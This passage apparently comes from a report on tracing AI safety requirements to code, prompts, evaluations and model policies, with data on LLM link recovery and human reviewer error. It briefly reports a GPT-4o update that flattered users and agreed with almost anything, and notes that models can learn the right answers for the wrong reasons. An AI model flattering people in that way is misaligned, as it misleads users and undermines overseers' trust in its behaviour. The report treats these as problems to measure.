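In one iTrust use case, a health worker opens a laboratory procedure and sees the patient's name, the procedure's code and status, the time, and the technician's name. The answer key links this use case to six files, but the tools missed some of them. The single agent with the cautious prompt found one and proposed four wrong files. Debate with the same prompt found three and proposed five wrong ones. Debate with the recall-seeking prompt found four and proposed 12 wrong ones.

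The file that every method found has comments that nearly repeat the use case. The other files are less obvious because the laboratory record stores only identification numbers, and code elsewhere looks up the names. The comments in one of those files describe authentication and don't mention laboratories. Yet a mistake there could put the wrong name on a laboratory result, so an engineer who changes the file needs its link to the use case.

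### How much checking the scores imply

Based on average precision and recall, retrieval with the cautious prompt finds about 42 of every 100 true links and adds 55 wrong ones. With the recall-seeking prompt, the single agent finds 81 and adds 374 wrong ones, and debate finds 71 and adds 219.

These figures are approximate, since averaging percentages gives each project equal weight whatever its size. Adding up the actual links makes all three methods look slightly worse. In this table, each cell gives true links found and wrong links proposed, per 100 true links:

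| Method | eTour | iTrust | Dronology | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cautious prompt | 55 / 47 | 48 / 106 | 24 / 28 | 41 / 57 |
| Single agent, recall-seeking prompt | 87 / 283 | 86 / 655 | 70 / 312 | 80 / 402 |
| Debate, recall-seeking prompt | 83 / 175 | 79 / 450 | 50 / 141 | 69 / 241 |

The averages don't show the large differences between projects. On iTrust, debate removes almost a third of the wrong links a reviewer would see and loses only six or seven true ones per 100. On Dronology, it removes more than half of the wrong links but also loses 20 true ones per 100. A team can't know in advance which result its own project will resemble.

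If a person takes two minutes to check each candidate link, checking the candidates from all three projects would take 32 hours for retrieval, 102 for debate and 159 for the single agent. Checking all 46,822 possible pairs at that rate would take about 1,560 hours.

The single agent finds 106 more true links than debate does, but using it takes 57 more hours, or 32 minutes per extra link. Finding the remaining links by hand would take far longer. The single agent leaves 199 true links among the 42,063 pairs it did not propose, so a person would have to check about 211 pairs, which would take seven hours, to find each one. Spending 32 minutes on a link is easy to justify for a requirement about emergencies, and even seven hours might be, but neither is easy to justify for a requirement about fonts.

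These calculations assume that the person recognises every true link and rejects every wrong one, which is far from certain. Software alone is not good enough for safety work on projects like these, because the most complete method misses a fifth of the true links, and five out of six links it proposes are wrong.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that somebody should measure whether they do rather than assume it.

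### Why other studies report higher scores

*R2Code* reports an F1 score of 0.73 on iTrust, while the figures from Banerjee and colleagues give the single agent only about 0.20 with the recall-seeking prompt. One reason is that the papers use very different versions of iTrust. One has 131 requirements, 226 code files and 286 true links, and the other has 335 requirements, 1,818 pieces of code and 1,156 true links.

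Plain word matching had an F1 score of 0.59 on iTrust in *R2Code*'s experiment, but 0.22 in the one by Hey and Frattini. The method is broadly the same in both, so most of the difference must come from the data or the set-up. It is therefore fairer to compare methods within each paper. In *R2Code*'s experiment, ordinary retrieval with a language model scored 0.69, and the new method scored about 0.03 higher.

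*R2Code* splits each requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, splits the code in a similar way, and has a language model score how well the parts match. The model then writes an explanation for the link and checks the explanation against the requirement. Without this check, recall fell from 70.5% to 60.8%, and precision rose from 75.6% to 78.7%. The check doesn't compare the explanation with the code, so a plausible explanation that misdescribes the code could pass.

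The paper also reports 1,156 correct links for its method on iTrust. That is every true link in the dataset, which can't be right if recall was 70.5%. At that recall, the method would have found about 815 correct links, and each would have cost about $0.35 instead of the reported $0.25.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the types of item being linked. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* that the best method for linking issue reports to commits has an average F1 score of about 0.95, compared with about 0.70 for the best method for linking requirements to code. An issue report and a commit message are both ordinary prose, often about the same small change. Code is mostly keywords and calls to other code, and one requirement may depend on many files. In iTrust, for instance, a use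 case about logging in mentions email once, in a minor step, and the answer key links it to a file that sends email.

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested language models on pairs of texts that included no code. The prompt includes the field, the types of item and a specific question, such as whether a requirement satisfies a regulation. It also includes one example of a linked pair and one of an unlinked pair.

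| Items linked | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA requirements to design | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Use cases to test cases | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Use cases to interaction diagrams | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Health-software requirements to US privacy and security rules | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The last row is the most relevant to safety requirements because it covers links between product requirements and legal ones, here from HIPAA, the US law on health information. For every 100 true links, the method would find 84 and add about 121 wrong ones. This is far better than any result for code at similar recall, even though only about 1% of the possible pairs were true links and the models dated from 2024.

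The test sets are small, however. The HIPAA data has 78 true links, and the researchers kept 40% of the pairs for the final test, so the test had only about 31 true links. That gives the 84% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The test for interaction diagrams had around ten true links, so a single link changes recall by about ten points. The paper gives a spread of only 0.01 or 0.02 for most of its scores, but that measures how much the answers varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same pairs, not how well the method would do on other pairs.

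Small changes in prompt wording also mattered. Adding "directly" to the question of whether a design fulfils a requirement raised GPT-4o mini's precision from 0.38 to 0.49 without lowering recall. A small Llama model given a prompt containing the same word rejected nearly every pair and had a recall of 0.06. A different prompt raised its recall to 0.39. A company that changes the model behind its tracing tool should therefore test the prompt again. Alturayeif and colleagues recommend the method only as an aid to human analysts.

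### How the wording of requirements affects recovery

Hey and Frattini also studied whether badly written requirements are harder to trace. They labelled 189 use cases from eTour and iTrust for 28 types of defect, dropped 12 that hardly varied, and compared the rest with how well five recovery methods performed.

Requirements that share their code with many other requirements were harder to trace by every measure. Banerjee and colleagues explain why with an example from iTrust, where three use cases describe parts of one feature and each mentions only some of the words in the code. They found the same problem in 97 of the 105 iTrust use cases they examined.

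Long steps, pronouns that refer to earlier text, and negative statements also reduced precision. Negative statements are a problem for safety work because many safety requirements are prohibitions, such as the health assistant's requirement not to give diagnoses. Often no particular piece of code implements a prohibition, so a tool has little to match it with.

Some supposed defects in requirements seemed to improve link recovery. Guidelines advise against including implementation details in requirements, but those details give a tool more words to match. A team could improve its recovery scores by writing class names into its requirements, but it would then have to update the requirements each time a developer renamed a class, which is the kind of upkeep the tool should have removed.

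Hey and Frattini conclude that 13 of the 16 remaining defects had at least a weak effect on at least one of four measures. This total is less convincing than it seems because they count an effect as weak if a 50% interval around the estimate excludes zero, which happens about half the time even when there is no effect. With four measures per defect, between 8 and 15 of 16 defects with no effect would be expected to meet this standard, depending on how closely the measures are correlated. The results for individual defects that meet the stricter 95% standard are more reliable than the total.

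### Small, public and disputed test data

eTour and iTrust have about 12,400 and 14,600 lines of code. If a line takes ten tokens, an assumed figure, the single agent reads some 150,000 tokens for each iTrust requirement and about 19 million for all 131. A project with a million lines would need about ten million tokens per requirement, far more than GPT-5 can read at once. A team with such a project would have to choose which parts to show the model, which brings back the retrieval problem.

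*Advancing trace recovery evaluation*, an older thesis, found that most tests of recovery tools used small datasets, often from student projects. Most of the traceability researchers it surveyed considered student projects only partly representative of industry, but few had checked how representative the projects were before using them.

A newer case study, *Empirical Evaluation of Taxonomic Trace Links* (Abdeen, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues, 2026), uses industrial data and was written with staff at Ericsson, the telecommunications company. Taxonomic links connect two items by placing both in the same category of a shared classification, so nobody has to link every pair directly. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) uses language models to link goals and issues in the Rust programming language project to developer discussions. People then judge the links the models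 return. This avoids relying on an old answer key, but it can't measure how many true links the models missed, which is what a safety team most needs to know.

Results on the public datasets may also overstate how accurate language models are. Researchers have shared eTour and iTrust for years, along with the correct links, so GPT-5 may have been trained on both. Banerjee and colleagues don't discuss this among the limits of their study. If so, the model could do worse on a company's private code. Testing the same methods on a project that has never been public would show whether it does, and renaming everything in the old projects would be an easier but partial test.

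The answer keys are also open to dispute. In one eTour use case, a tourist leaves feedback on a site. The key includes the interface IDBVisitPR and its implementation, DBVisitPR. It also includes the interface IDBVisitBC but omits DBVisitBC, which, judging by the names, implements it. The single agent proposed DBVisitBC and the researchers scored it as wrong, although an engineer might well accept it. If one in 20 of the single agent's "wrong" links were actually correct, its precision over the three projects would rise from 17% to 21%.

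Answer keys can also include too many links. The Dronology requirement about waypoints accounts for 76 of the project's 393 true links, including one to a file called DummyLockObject. The single agent found 28 of the 76 with the recall-seeking prompt. Without that requirement, its recall on Dronology would rise from 70% to 78%. If experts can't agree on which files count, recall partly measures how well the tool matches the judgment of the key's author.

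None of the studies discussed here tests link recovery among policy clauses, system prompts and evaluations. The closest are the HIPAA test, which resembles linking requirements to policy, and the test on use cases and test cases, which resembles linking instructions to evaluations. Both suggest that automated recovery might work better on an AI developer's documents of this kind than on code, but they contain so few true links that this evidence is only preliminary.

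A company could measure a tool's recall on its own documents by hiding 100 links that people have already confirmed and counting how many the tool finds. If the tool found 80, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The true recall could still be lower, because the links people have already recorded are probably the obvious ones.

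## What human reviewers do to machine-proposed links

When a tool proposes five wrong links for every right one, a person is usually expected to throw out the wrong ones. Safety work also needs this vetting because somebody has to answer for the result. Niu, Mahmoud and colleagues explain in *Departures from Optimality* that in such work a human analyst must check the tool's matrix and has the final say. But the analyst may still be wrong, and experiments on vetting have had discouraging results.

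### What 84 students did to their matrices

The main experiments used ChangeStyle, a small program that formats Java code. It has 32 requirements and 17 tests, which makes 544 possible pairs, and the researchers agreed that 23 of these were true links. Each participant received a matrix whose errors the researchers knew, and had about an hour to remove wrong links and add missing ones.

Twenty-six students at two universities took part in the first round. Those who started with the worst matrices improved them greatly, while almost everyone who started with one of the best made it worse. This surprised the researchers, who extended the experiment to 84 people, including the original 26. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) reports the full results. The link counts below are approximate because they are calculated from each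 group's average precision and recall.

| Starting matrix | Participants | True links, before → after | Wrong links, before → after | F2, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few true links, many wrong | 10 | 7 → 15 | 20 → 8 | 29% → 64% |
| Most true links, many wrong | 26 | 17 → 14 | 35 → 12 | 51% → 58% |
| Few true links, few wrong | 14 | 7 → 12 | 2 → 8 | 40% → 51% |
| Most true links, few wrong | 34 | 16 → 15 | 5 → 5 | 72% → 65% |

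The best matrices lost an average of seven points, but individual results varied a lot. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants who had them improved them, so the pattern is less uniform than it looked in the first round.

The second row matters most for links from language models, because a prompt that favors recall produces this kind of matrix. Participants removed about two thirds of the wrong links but also about 15% of the true ones. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, the single agent proposed 80 true links and 402 wrong ones for every 100 that existed. At the same rates of removal, reviewers would approve about 68 true links and 142 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the approved matrix would be wrong. This is only an illustration, since GPT-5's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those in the experiment.

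The 84 participants' final matrices averaged 61% recall and 64% precision. No participant produced the correct matrix, although each of the 23 true links was found by at least one of them.

The quality of the starting matrix was the best predictor of how much a matrix changed. Starting precision and recall together accounted for about 45% of the variation in how much precision changed, 44% for recall and 29% for F2, but starting quality did not significantly predict the final recall or F2. The researchers also tested eleven other factors, including experience, confidence, time taken and whether people used software or paper. Only the effort people said they had put into checking the proposed links had a significant effect. The 14 people who reported the most effort rejected many true links, so they ended with a recall of 45%, compared with 65% for those who reported less.

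This effect may not be real. Eleven factors and six outcomes make 66 tests, and about three of those would look significant by chance alone. Four did, all for this one factor and on outcomes that overlap heavily. If the effect is real, it is awkward for a safety manager, who would naturally ask for careful checking.

### Why good matrices got worse

Regression to the mean can't explain these results, because the researchers assigned the starting matrices and knew exactly how good each one was. It can produce this kind of pattern when the starting scores are partly luck. For example, the pupils with the best marks on one test will probably get lower marks on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time.

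Participants finished with matrices of about the same accuracy wherever they started, which explains much of why good matrices got worse and poor ones got better. Those given the worst initial matrices finished with an F2 of 64%, and those given the best finished with 65%. *Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010) describes the final matrices of the first 33 participants as converging on a "hot spot". Average matrix size ranged from about 9 to 52 links across the groups at the start, but only from 20 to 26 at the end, close to the true number of 23. Participants seem to have relied largely on their own judgment rather than the tool's output.

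This leaves open why the participants' own judgment was not better. They may have felt pressure to change something, since returning an untouched matrix after an hour looks like not doing the job. They may have had a sensible definition of a link that differed from the researchers' definition. Or they may have made mistakes. All three explanations would lead people to remove links that the answer key counts as true and add links that it counts as wrong, so the results can't separate them. Many participants accepted the same false links, which suggests that some pairs were confusing or disputable. Pressure to change something would probably have spread the errors more evenly. To test for that pressure, researchers could give all participants a perfect matrix and tell only half of them that they may approve it unchanged.

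Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2018), in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, suspect that reviewers make mistakes by overthinking links. In earlier activity logs, participants tended to get a link wrong when they took unusually long over it or reversed a decision. But hard links take longer to judge, so difficulty may explain both the slowness and the errors. In a pilot with 14 people, nine saw pop-up warnings when they hesitated or backtracked. Their recall was 96%, compared with 78% for the five who saw no warnings. The pilot is weak evidence because many more people dropped out of the no-warning group. The figures are also inconsistent, because everyone started with the same matrix, yet the group with the lower final recall supposedly gained more true links.

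All these participants were students working on one small program that was new to them, and the 84 got course credit however well they did. An engineer who helped build the invented health assistant and might be held responsible for its failures would probably do better. But that engineer might have 2,000 links to check instead of a few dozen, and could get tired or careless.

### What counts as a link depends on the task

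Reviewers also rejected many correct links in an experiment by Niu, Wang and Gupta. The experiment gave three groups of 30 students different tasks for the same requirement, which came from iTrust and is linked to 20 pieces of code in the answer key. Software supplied a list of candidates that included about 90% of the correct links. Participants could reject candidates but not add links. Those asked to change or reuse the requirement had to choose their links before editing any code.

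| Task | Recall after vetting | Precision after vetting | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 56% | 57% | 0.14 |
| Change | 62% | 71% | 0.44 |
| Reuse | 72% | 57% | 0.45 |

The agreement score is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. The people doing verification, the task closest to safety assurance, rejected more than a third of the correct links they were offered and barely agreed with one another. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant.

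The finding that about 20% of links are "gray" comes from comparing only the change and reuse groups, which had 43 links in common. Both groups voted 13 of these true and 21 false. The other nine, or 21%, were gray: one group voted the link true while the other was divided or voted it false. Participants who solved their task edited most of the gray links for that task and none of the gray links for the other task. The researchers did not count gray links for the verification group because its members disagreed about most links.

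A company could try to improve agreement by asking reviewers a more concrete question. "If the assistant stopped telling people to call emergency services, would this evaluation fail?" leaves much less to interpretation than "Is this evaluation linked to the emergency requirement?" The experiment suggests that people agree more when they know what a link is for, but it doesn't establish that they are right more often.

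### Reviewing the output of language models

Good tests of how well people vet links proposed by current language models are hard to find. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, for example, uses people's judgments to score the models, so it can't show how often those judgments are wrong.

The closest recent study is *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini write requirements for two existing programs, including 41 that the programs were not supposed to meet. The model then picked out the code that seemed to implement each requirement, and PhD students used this code to judge whether the program met it. The paper's tables imply that the students answered "yes" for 38 of the 41, or 93%. The text gives 73.8%, but that appears to be a different figure from the same tables.

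The researchers blame the model for writing requirements that the programs actually met. They may be right, but people who see only the code a model picked out may also be too ready to accept it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody checked the 41 requirements against an independent answer key. A second set of reviewers rated the requirements' wording blind, but didn't assess whether the programs met them.

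Explanations may help reviewers judge proposed links. In *Generating and Visualizing Trace Link Explanations* (2022), Liu, Lin and colleagues asked eight graduate students to vet 30 links, 18 correct and 12 wrong, from health records, a NASA telescope and train control. For half of the links, the students also saw definitions of technical terms and lines connecting related concepts. They judged those links significantly more accurately, although the sample was too small to show an effect in any one field.

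These explanations drew on glossaries and other texts. A language model that argues for its own link could have a different effect, since a fluent argument might make a wrong link more convincing. The study does not report results for the 12 wrong links separately, so it doesn't show whether this happens. *Vetting automatically generated trace links* (Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 33 people in which the content of the linked items was more useful to reviewers than information about their context. The health assistant's reviewers should therefore see the full requirement and the actual test messages, not just a summary of why they match.

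### Testing the reviewers

A signature on a reviewed traceability matrix shows that somebody took responsibility for it, but not how many of its links are wrong. *Towards Overcoming Human Analyst Fallibility in the Requirements Tracing Process* (Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) calls reviewers' results "predictably imperfect". If so, a company can measure how many errors its own reviewers make. *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods* (Kong, 2012) similarly proposes scoring analysts to identify those who trace well.

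One way to do this is to plant links whose status the company already knows. Suppose a tool proposes 500 links for the health assistant:

1. Somebody outside the review prepares 60 wrong links and 60 correct ones. A wrong one might connect the emergency requirement to an evaluation that accepts "see a doctor soon" as an answer.
2. Two other people confirm that the wrong links really are wrong and the correct ones correct. Korn and colleagues had no such check on their 41 requirements.
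3. The organiser shuffles all 120 into the tool's candidates. The reviewer knows that there are planted links but not which ones they are.
4. After the review, the organiser scores the planted links and removes them from the matrix.

Say the reviewer rejects 48 of the 60 planted wrong links and 6 of the 60 correct ones. The reviewer therefore accepts 20% of wrong links and 90% of correct ones. If the same person accepts 250 of the tool's 500 candidates, and T is the number of true links among the 500, then

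250 = 0.9 × T + 0.2 × (500 − T)

This gives a T of about 214, so about 286 of the candidates were wrong and the reviewer accepted about 57 of them. About 23% of the links in the approved matrix would be wrong.

That estimate is rough because, with only 60 planted wrong links, the 80% detection rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. About 25 of the approved links would be wrong if the true rate were 90%, and about 100 if it were 70%. Halving the margin would take four times as many planted links. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate the reviewer's detection rate. The company's past mistakes are a good source of realistic errors.

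The alternative is independent double review, in which two people judge the same candidates without seeing each other's decisions and a third settles their disagreements. Suppose the first reviewer rejects 200 wrong links and the second rejects 180, including 150 of the first reviewer's 200, or 75%. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all the wrong links, there are 180 / 0.75 = 240 in total. Together the reviewers caught 230, so both missed about ten.

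This works only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both misjudge the same links, as many of the ChangeStyle participants did, more than ten wrong links will have got through, so the company should treat ten as a minimum. Planted errors don't have this problem, because the organiser knows the right answers in advance. They also save time, since judging 120 planted links at two minutes each takes four hours, compared with about 17 for a second review of all 500 candidates.

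A second review improves the matrix as well as measuring it. To decide what to retest, the company can keep every link that either reviewer accepted. Two people who each find 61% of the true links would together find about 85%, if their misses were independent. The company can count only the links that both accepted when it claims coverage, since both reviewers would then have to accept a wrong link for it to be counted.

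## What changes when models, prompts and policies are traced

Most of the evidence on how trace links break and how well software repairs them comes from ordinary programs, where a requirement can link to code that an engineer can read, such as the health assistant's DoseChecker. Nobody can identify the part of a language model that makes it tell someone with chest pain to call emergency services. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and the numbers that shape this answer also shape answers on unrelated subjects, such as tax returns.

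OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, illustrates the difference. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation". A clause in it can link to things that influence the model's behaviour or measure it, but there is no equivalent of DoseChecker for it to link to.

### Where a link from a behavioural rule can lead

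The health assistant's emergency requirement could link to four kinds of item:

| Item | What the link can show | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, such as sample emergency conversations | The developer tried to teach the behaviour | The model learned something else from the samples |
| An instruction in the system prompt | The deployer told the model what to do | The model ignores the instruction, or another one conflicts with it |
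| A test result | One version of the model behaved correctly in the tested cases | Any new version of the model |
| A safeguard outside the model, such as a filter that detects emergencies | Ordinary code does part of the job | The changes that break any link to code |

A link from a requirement to training data mainly records what developers intended the data to teach. OpenAI says its models depart from the Model Spec because training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach the opposite of what it says, and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Directly measuring what the sample conversations contributed would require training the model with and without them, which costs far too much to do for every requirement.

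OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. When a model fails a test, it may have a bug, or the clause being tested may describe something OpenAI hasn't trained it to do yet. Readers of the result need to know which, so each clause in a trace matrix should have a date from which the company expects its models to comply.

Test results are the best evidence of what a model does, but retraining can invalidate all of them at once. If the health assistant has 50 safety requirements and 200 evaluations, then after a model change all 200 results are for a model that users no longer talk to. The links from the requirements to the evaluations still hold, because the emergency messages test the same thing whichever model answers them.

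In ordinary software, engineers use traceability links to decide what to retest. Running the 200 emergency messages would cost around seven cents at the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues reported for a small model, so a company could rerun every test after every change and would need the links mainly to know which rule each test checks. But if doctors have to grade the replies, at a minute each, the same evaluation takes more than three hours of their time, and the company again needs the links to choose what to retest.

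### How often OpenAI changes things

This table shows some of the changes OpenAI made in 2025 and 2026. All but the last come from its *Model Release Notes*, and the last comes from its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

| Date | Item | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Model | GPT-4o becomes "more proactive" in conversation |
| 29 April 2025 | Model | OpenAI reverses that update because the model is too agreeable |
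| 12 May 2025 | System prompt | New instructions on when GPT-4o should generate images |
| 12 September 2025 | Model Spec | New rules for agents, including one on side effects |
| 3 October 2025 | Model and routing | GPT-5 Instant gets better at recognising distress and takes over more of those conversations |
| 27 October 2025 | Model Spec | The self-harm section now covers delusions and mania |
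| 18 December 2025 | Model Spec | New principles for users under 18 |
| 22 January 2026 | System prompt | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| 4 February 2026 | Setting | OpenAI restores a thinking level that it had lowered by accident |
| 3 and 5 March 2026 | Model | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 11 March 2026 | Model | OpenAI removes GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT |
| 9 July 2026 | Model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
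| 18 August 2026 | Model Spec | Changes on teenagers and false premises; guidance for older models removed |
| 29 October 2026 | Model Spec | Reorganisation around five values |

Between 1 January and 18 August 2026, the notes list 12 changes to how OpenAI's models answer, counting releases, updates, one prompt edit and changes to thinking time. That is one every 19 days on average, but ten came before 20 March. The Model Spec changes more slowly. Its five updates from September 2025 to October 2026 were 45 to 243 days apart, with an average gap of 103 days. OpenAI also issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, in April 2025.

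These counts cover several models, so they overstate how often any one of them changes. The notes are also incomplete, with an entry for an update to GPT-5.5 Instant but none for the release of GPT-5.5. Anyone using only these notes to work out which model was in use on a given day would get some days wrong.

OpenAI meant to shorten how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on an answer at two of its thinking levels, but it accidentally lowered the "Extended" level too. The error lasted from 10 January to 4 February. During that time, a test result from December matched the model and perhaps the prompt in use, but not the amount of thinking. Evidence tied to a version should therefore record the settings as well.

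The model a user selects may not be the one that answers. OpenAI was already sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models when, in October 2025, it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model. A company that traced its rule on distress to the model named on the screen would have checked the wrong test results. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, conversations that had started with it continued with a newer model, so an evaluation in which one model handles the whole conversation doesn't quite match what those users experienced.

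A company that tests a new model before switching to it can avoid a gap in its evidence. But if its supplier changes the model without warning every 19 days and retesting takes five days, the company's results are out of date about 26% of the time. Fixing the version helps, and OpenAI offers developers dated models as well as names that always point to the newest one. But a supplier can withdraw even a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reproduces a system prompt of 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. A health assistant built on Fable 5 would have needed a second model, with its own test results, within three days of Fable 5's release.

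### Prompt edits and their missing reasons

System prompts are easier to trace than models because people can read them and compare versions. Some of their rules closely resemble safety requirements. For example, the Opus 5 prompt covers questions about over-the-counter medicine for a child. If the person gives neither age nor weight, the model should ask for both. It should take the dose from the product's label. If it can't find the label, it should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor rather than give a number from memory. An evaluator could turn each of these instructions into a test.

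Some rules include their reason. The same prompt tells the model to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders' helpline instead of an older one run by NEDA, because the older one has permanently closed. Suppose an evaluation's answer key still lists the old number. The key was correct when it was written, and nobody has edited the requirement or the test since, but the evaluation now fails a model for giving good advice. Software that watches for edits to either one would not flag the problem.

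People outside the company have to guess why other rules exist. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared Anthropic's prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt has a long section forbidding the reproduction of lyrics, which Willison suspects is connected to a lawsuit by music publishers reported days earlier. He may well be right, but nothing in the prompt confirms it. Gotel and Finkelstein found that this kind of backward tracing caused most of the trouble in the 1990s.

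Developers in ordinary software projects often change prompts without noting it. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public code repositories. Developers mentioned the prompt change in the commit message only 21.9% of the time. They made most of the edits while adding features, so the message was probably about the feature. Tools that build links from commit messages would miss most of these edits or attach them to the developer's other work. A company with a formal release process may do better than these public repositories.

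A rule removed from a published prompt may still be in force. The published Fable 5 prompt instructed the model to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. The 5.1 prompt doesn't mention ending conversations. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described similar rules and attributed them to unpublished instructions that Anthropic adds to the prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. An outsider who compared the two published prompts would have recorded the rule as retired, though it had probably moved to unpublished instructions.

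The developer can also drop a rule because the model no longer needs it. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but according to OpenAI, newer models learn to do this in training. It then makes sense to retire the instruction but keep the test, which is the only way to notice if the next model loses the habit. Willison's list of changes in Fable 5.1 includes the removal of some rules against encouraging users to depend on the model. A company with a requirement about dependence should keep the requirement and its evaluation, and mark only the link to the instruction as gone.

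A safety fix made in a prompt doesn't apply when the model is used without that prompt. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models responded worse than earlier ones in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai, largely fixed the problem. Those updates don't apply to the programming interface through which other companies use the same models. A company that builds on that interface can't rely on the results Anthropic obtained with the updated prompt, and has to write and test its own instruction.

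### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with many passages moved or reworded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what OpenAI added and dropped. This table draws on both articles to work out how each kind of change would affect an evaluation linked to the old text.

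| Part of the Model Spec | What OpenAI did | Effect on a linked evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Red-line principles | Kept them unchanged | None, apart from the version number |
| Chain of command, which settles conflicts between instructions | Kept the basic order and moved it into the section on human intent | The link needs a new address, and someone should reread the updated wording |
| "Control and communicate side effects" | Moved it from root level to user level and expanded the guidance | The right answer may change if the user has allowed the side effect |
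| Two sources of risk, "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" | Merged them into failures that originate with the model | Tests for one could disappear without leaving the heading empty |
| "Love humanity" and "Be curious" | Removed them as separate sections | The tests have no source unless someone finds where the content went |
| Most of the detailed style guidance | Retired it | The tests become orphans |
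| Use of memories and other context | Added a section | Old tests may not cover it |

The change to side effects is the easiest to overlook. The Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, while a user can override a user-level rule by saying so. In an invented test, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and adds, "Delete whatever you like, and don't bother telling me." An agent that permanently deletes files without mentioning it might fail if the rule is root-level but pass if it is user-level. Mowshowitz reports an answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus that the change made no practical difference because users could already permit such things. The test's owner has to read both versions to decide whether that is right. Software that compares wording wouldn't help much, since the heading is the same and the important difference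 is the authority label.

A neighbouring root-level rule can change how older tests should be graded. It requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. If an older test describes a pretend company and lets the agent delete its pretend database, the test's author may have graded the deletion as harmless, but it could now be a violation.

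The section on context needs a different kind of evaluation. In an example from KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks for help with a message to colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Single-message evaluations can't test this, because the model would have nothing to reveal. The evaluator has to supply the earlier conversation or a stored memory, so the result depends on that text as well as on the model and the prompt. In ordinary use, the company doesn't control that text, since every user's memories are different.

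OpenAI also replaced "the assistant" with "GPT" throughout. A tool that flags every link whose text has changed would flag nearly all of them for this reason alone. Checking 300 links at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, most of it wasted. OpenAI could avoid much of this work by making the same replacement in the old text before comparing the versions, although the scattered rewording would still trigger many flags.

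Rewriting a policy also makes scores from different years harder to compare. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It published a chart of how well successive models complied, and explained that a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by newer policies. Suppose an old model scores 92% on the old tests and 88% on the new ones, and its successor scores 94% on the new ones. The improvement is two points if the old model is scored on the old tests, and six if both models are scored on the new ones. The six-point figure is a fairer measure of progress towards the current policy, but the 88% doesn't show how well the old model followed the rules that existed when OpenAI released it.

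Good examples matter more in a document that relies on five broad values. OpenAI wants its examples to present difficult conflicts and resolve them clearly. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. If evaluators build tests from those examples, nearly every model will pass, and the matrix will show full coverage of clauses whose difficult parts nobody has tested.

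### A rule with no release test

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a trace matrix has an empty cell. The release notes of 25 April described the updated model as better at "guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", but users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI reversed the update four days later.

OpenAI's Model Spec at the time told models not to be sycophantic, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its other tests and a trial with a small group of users had good results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

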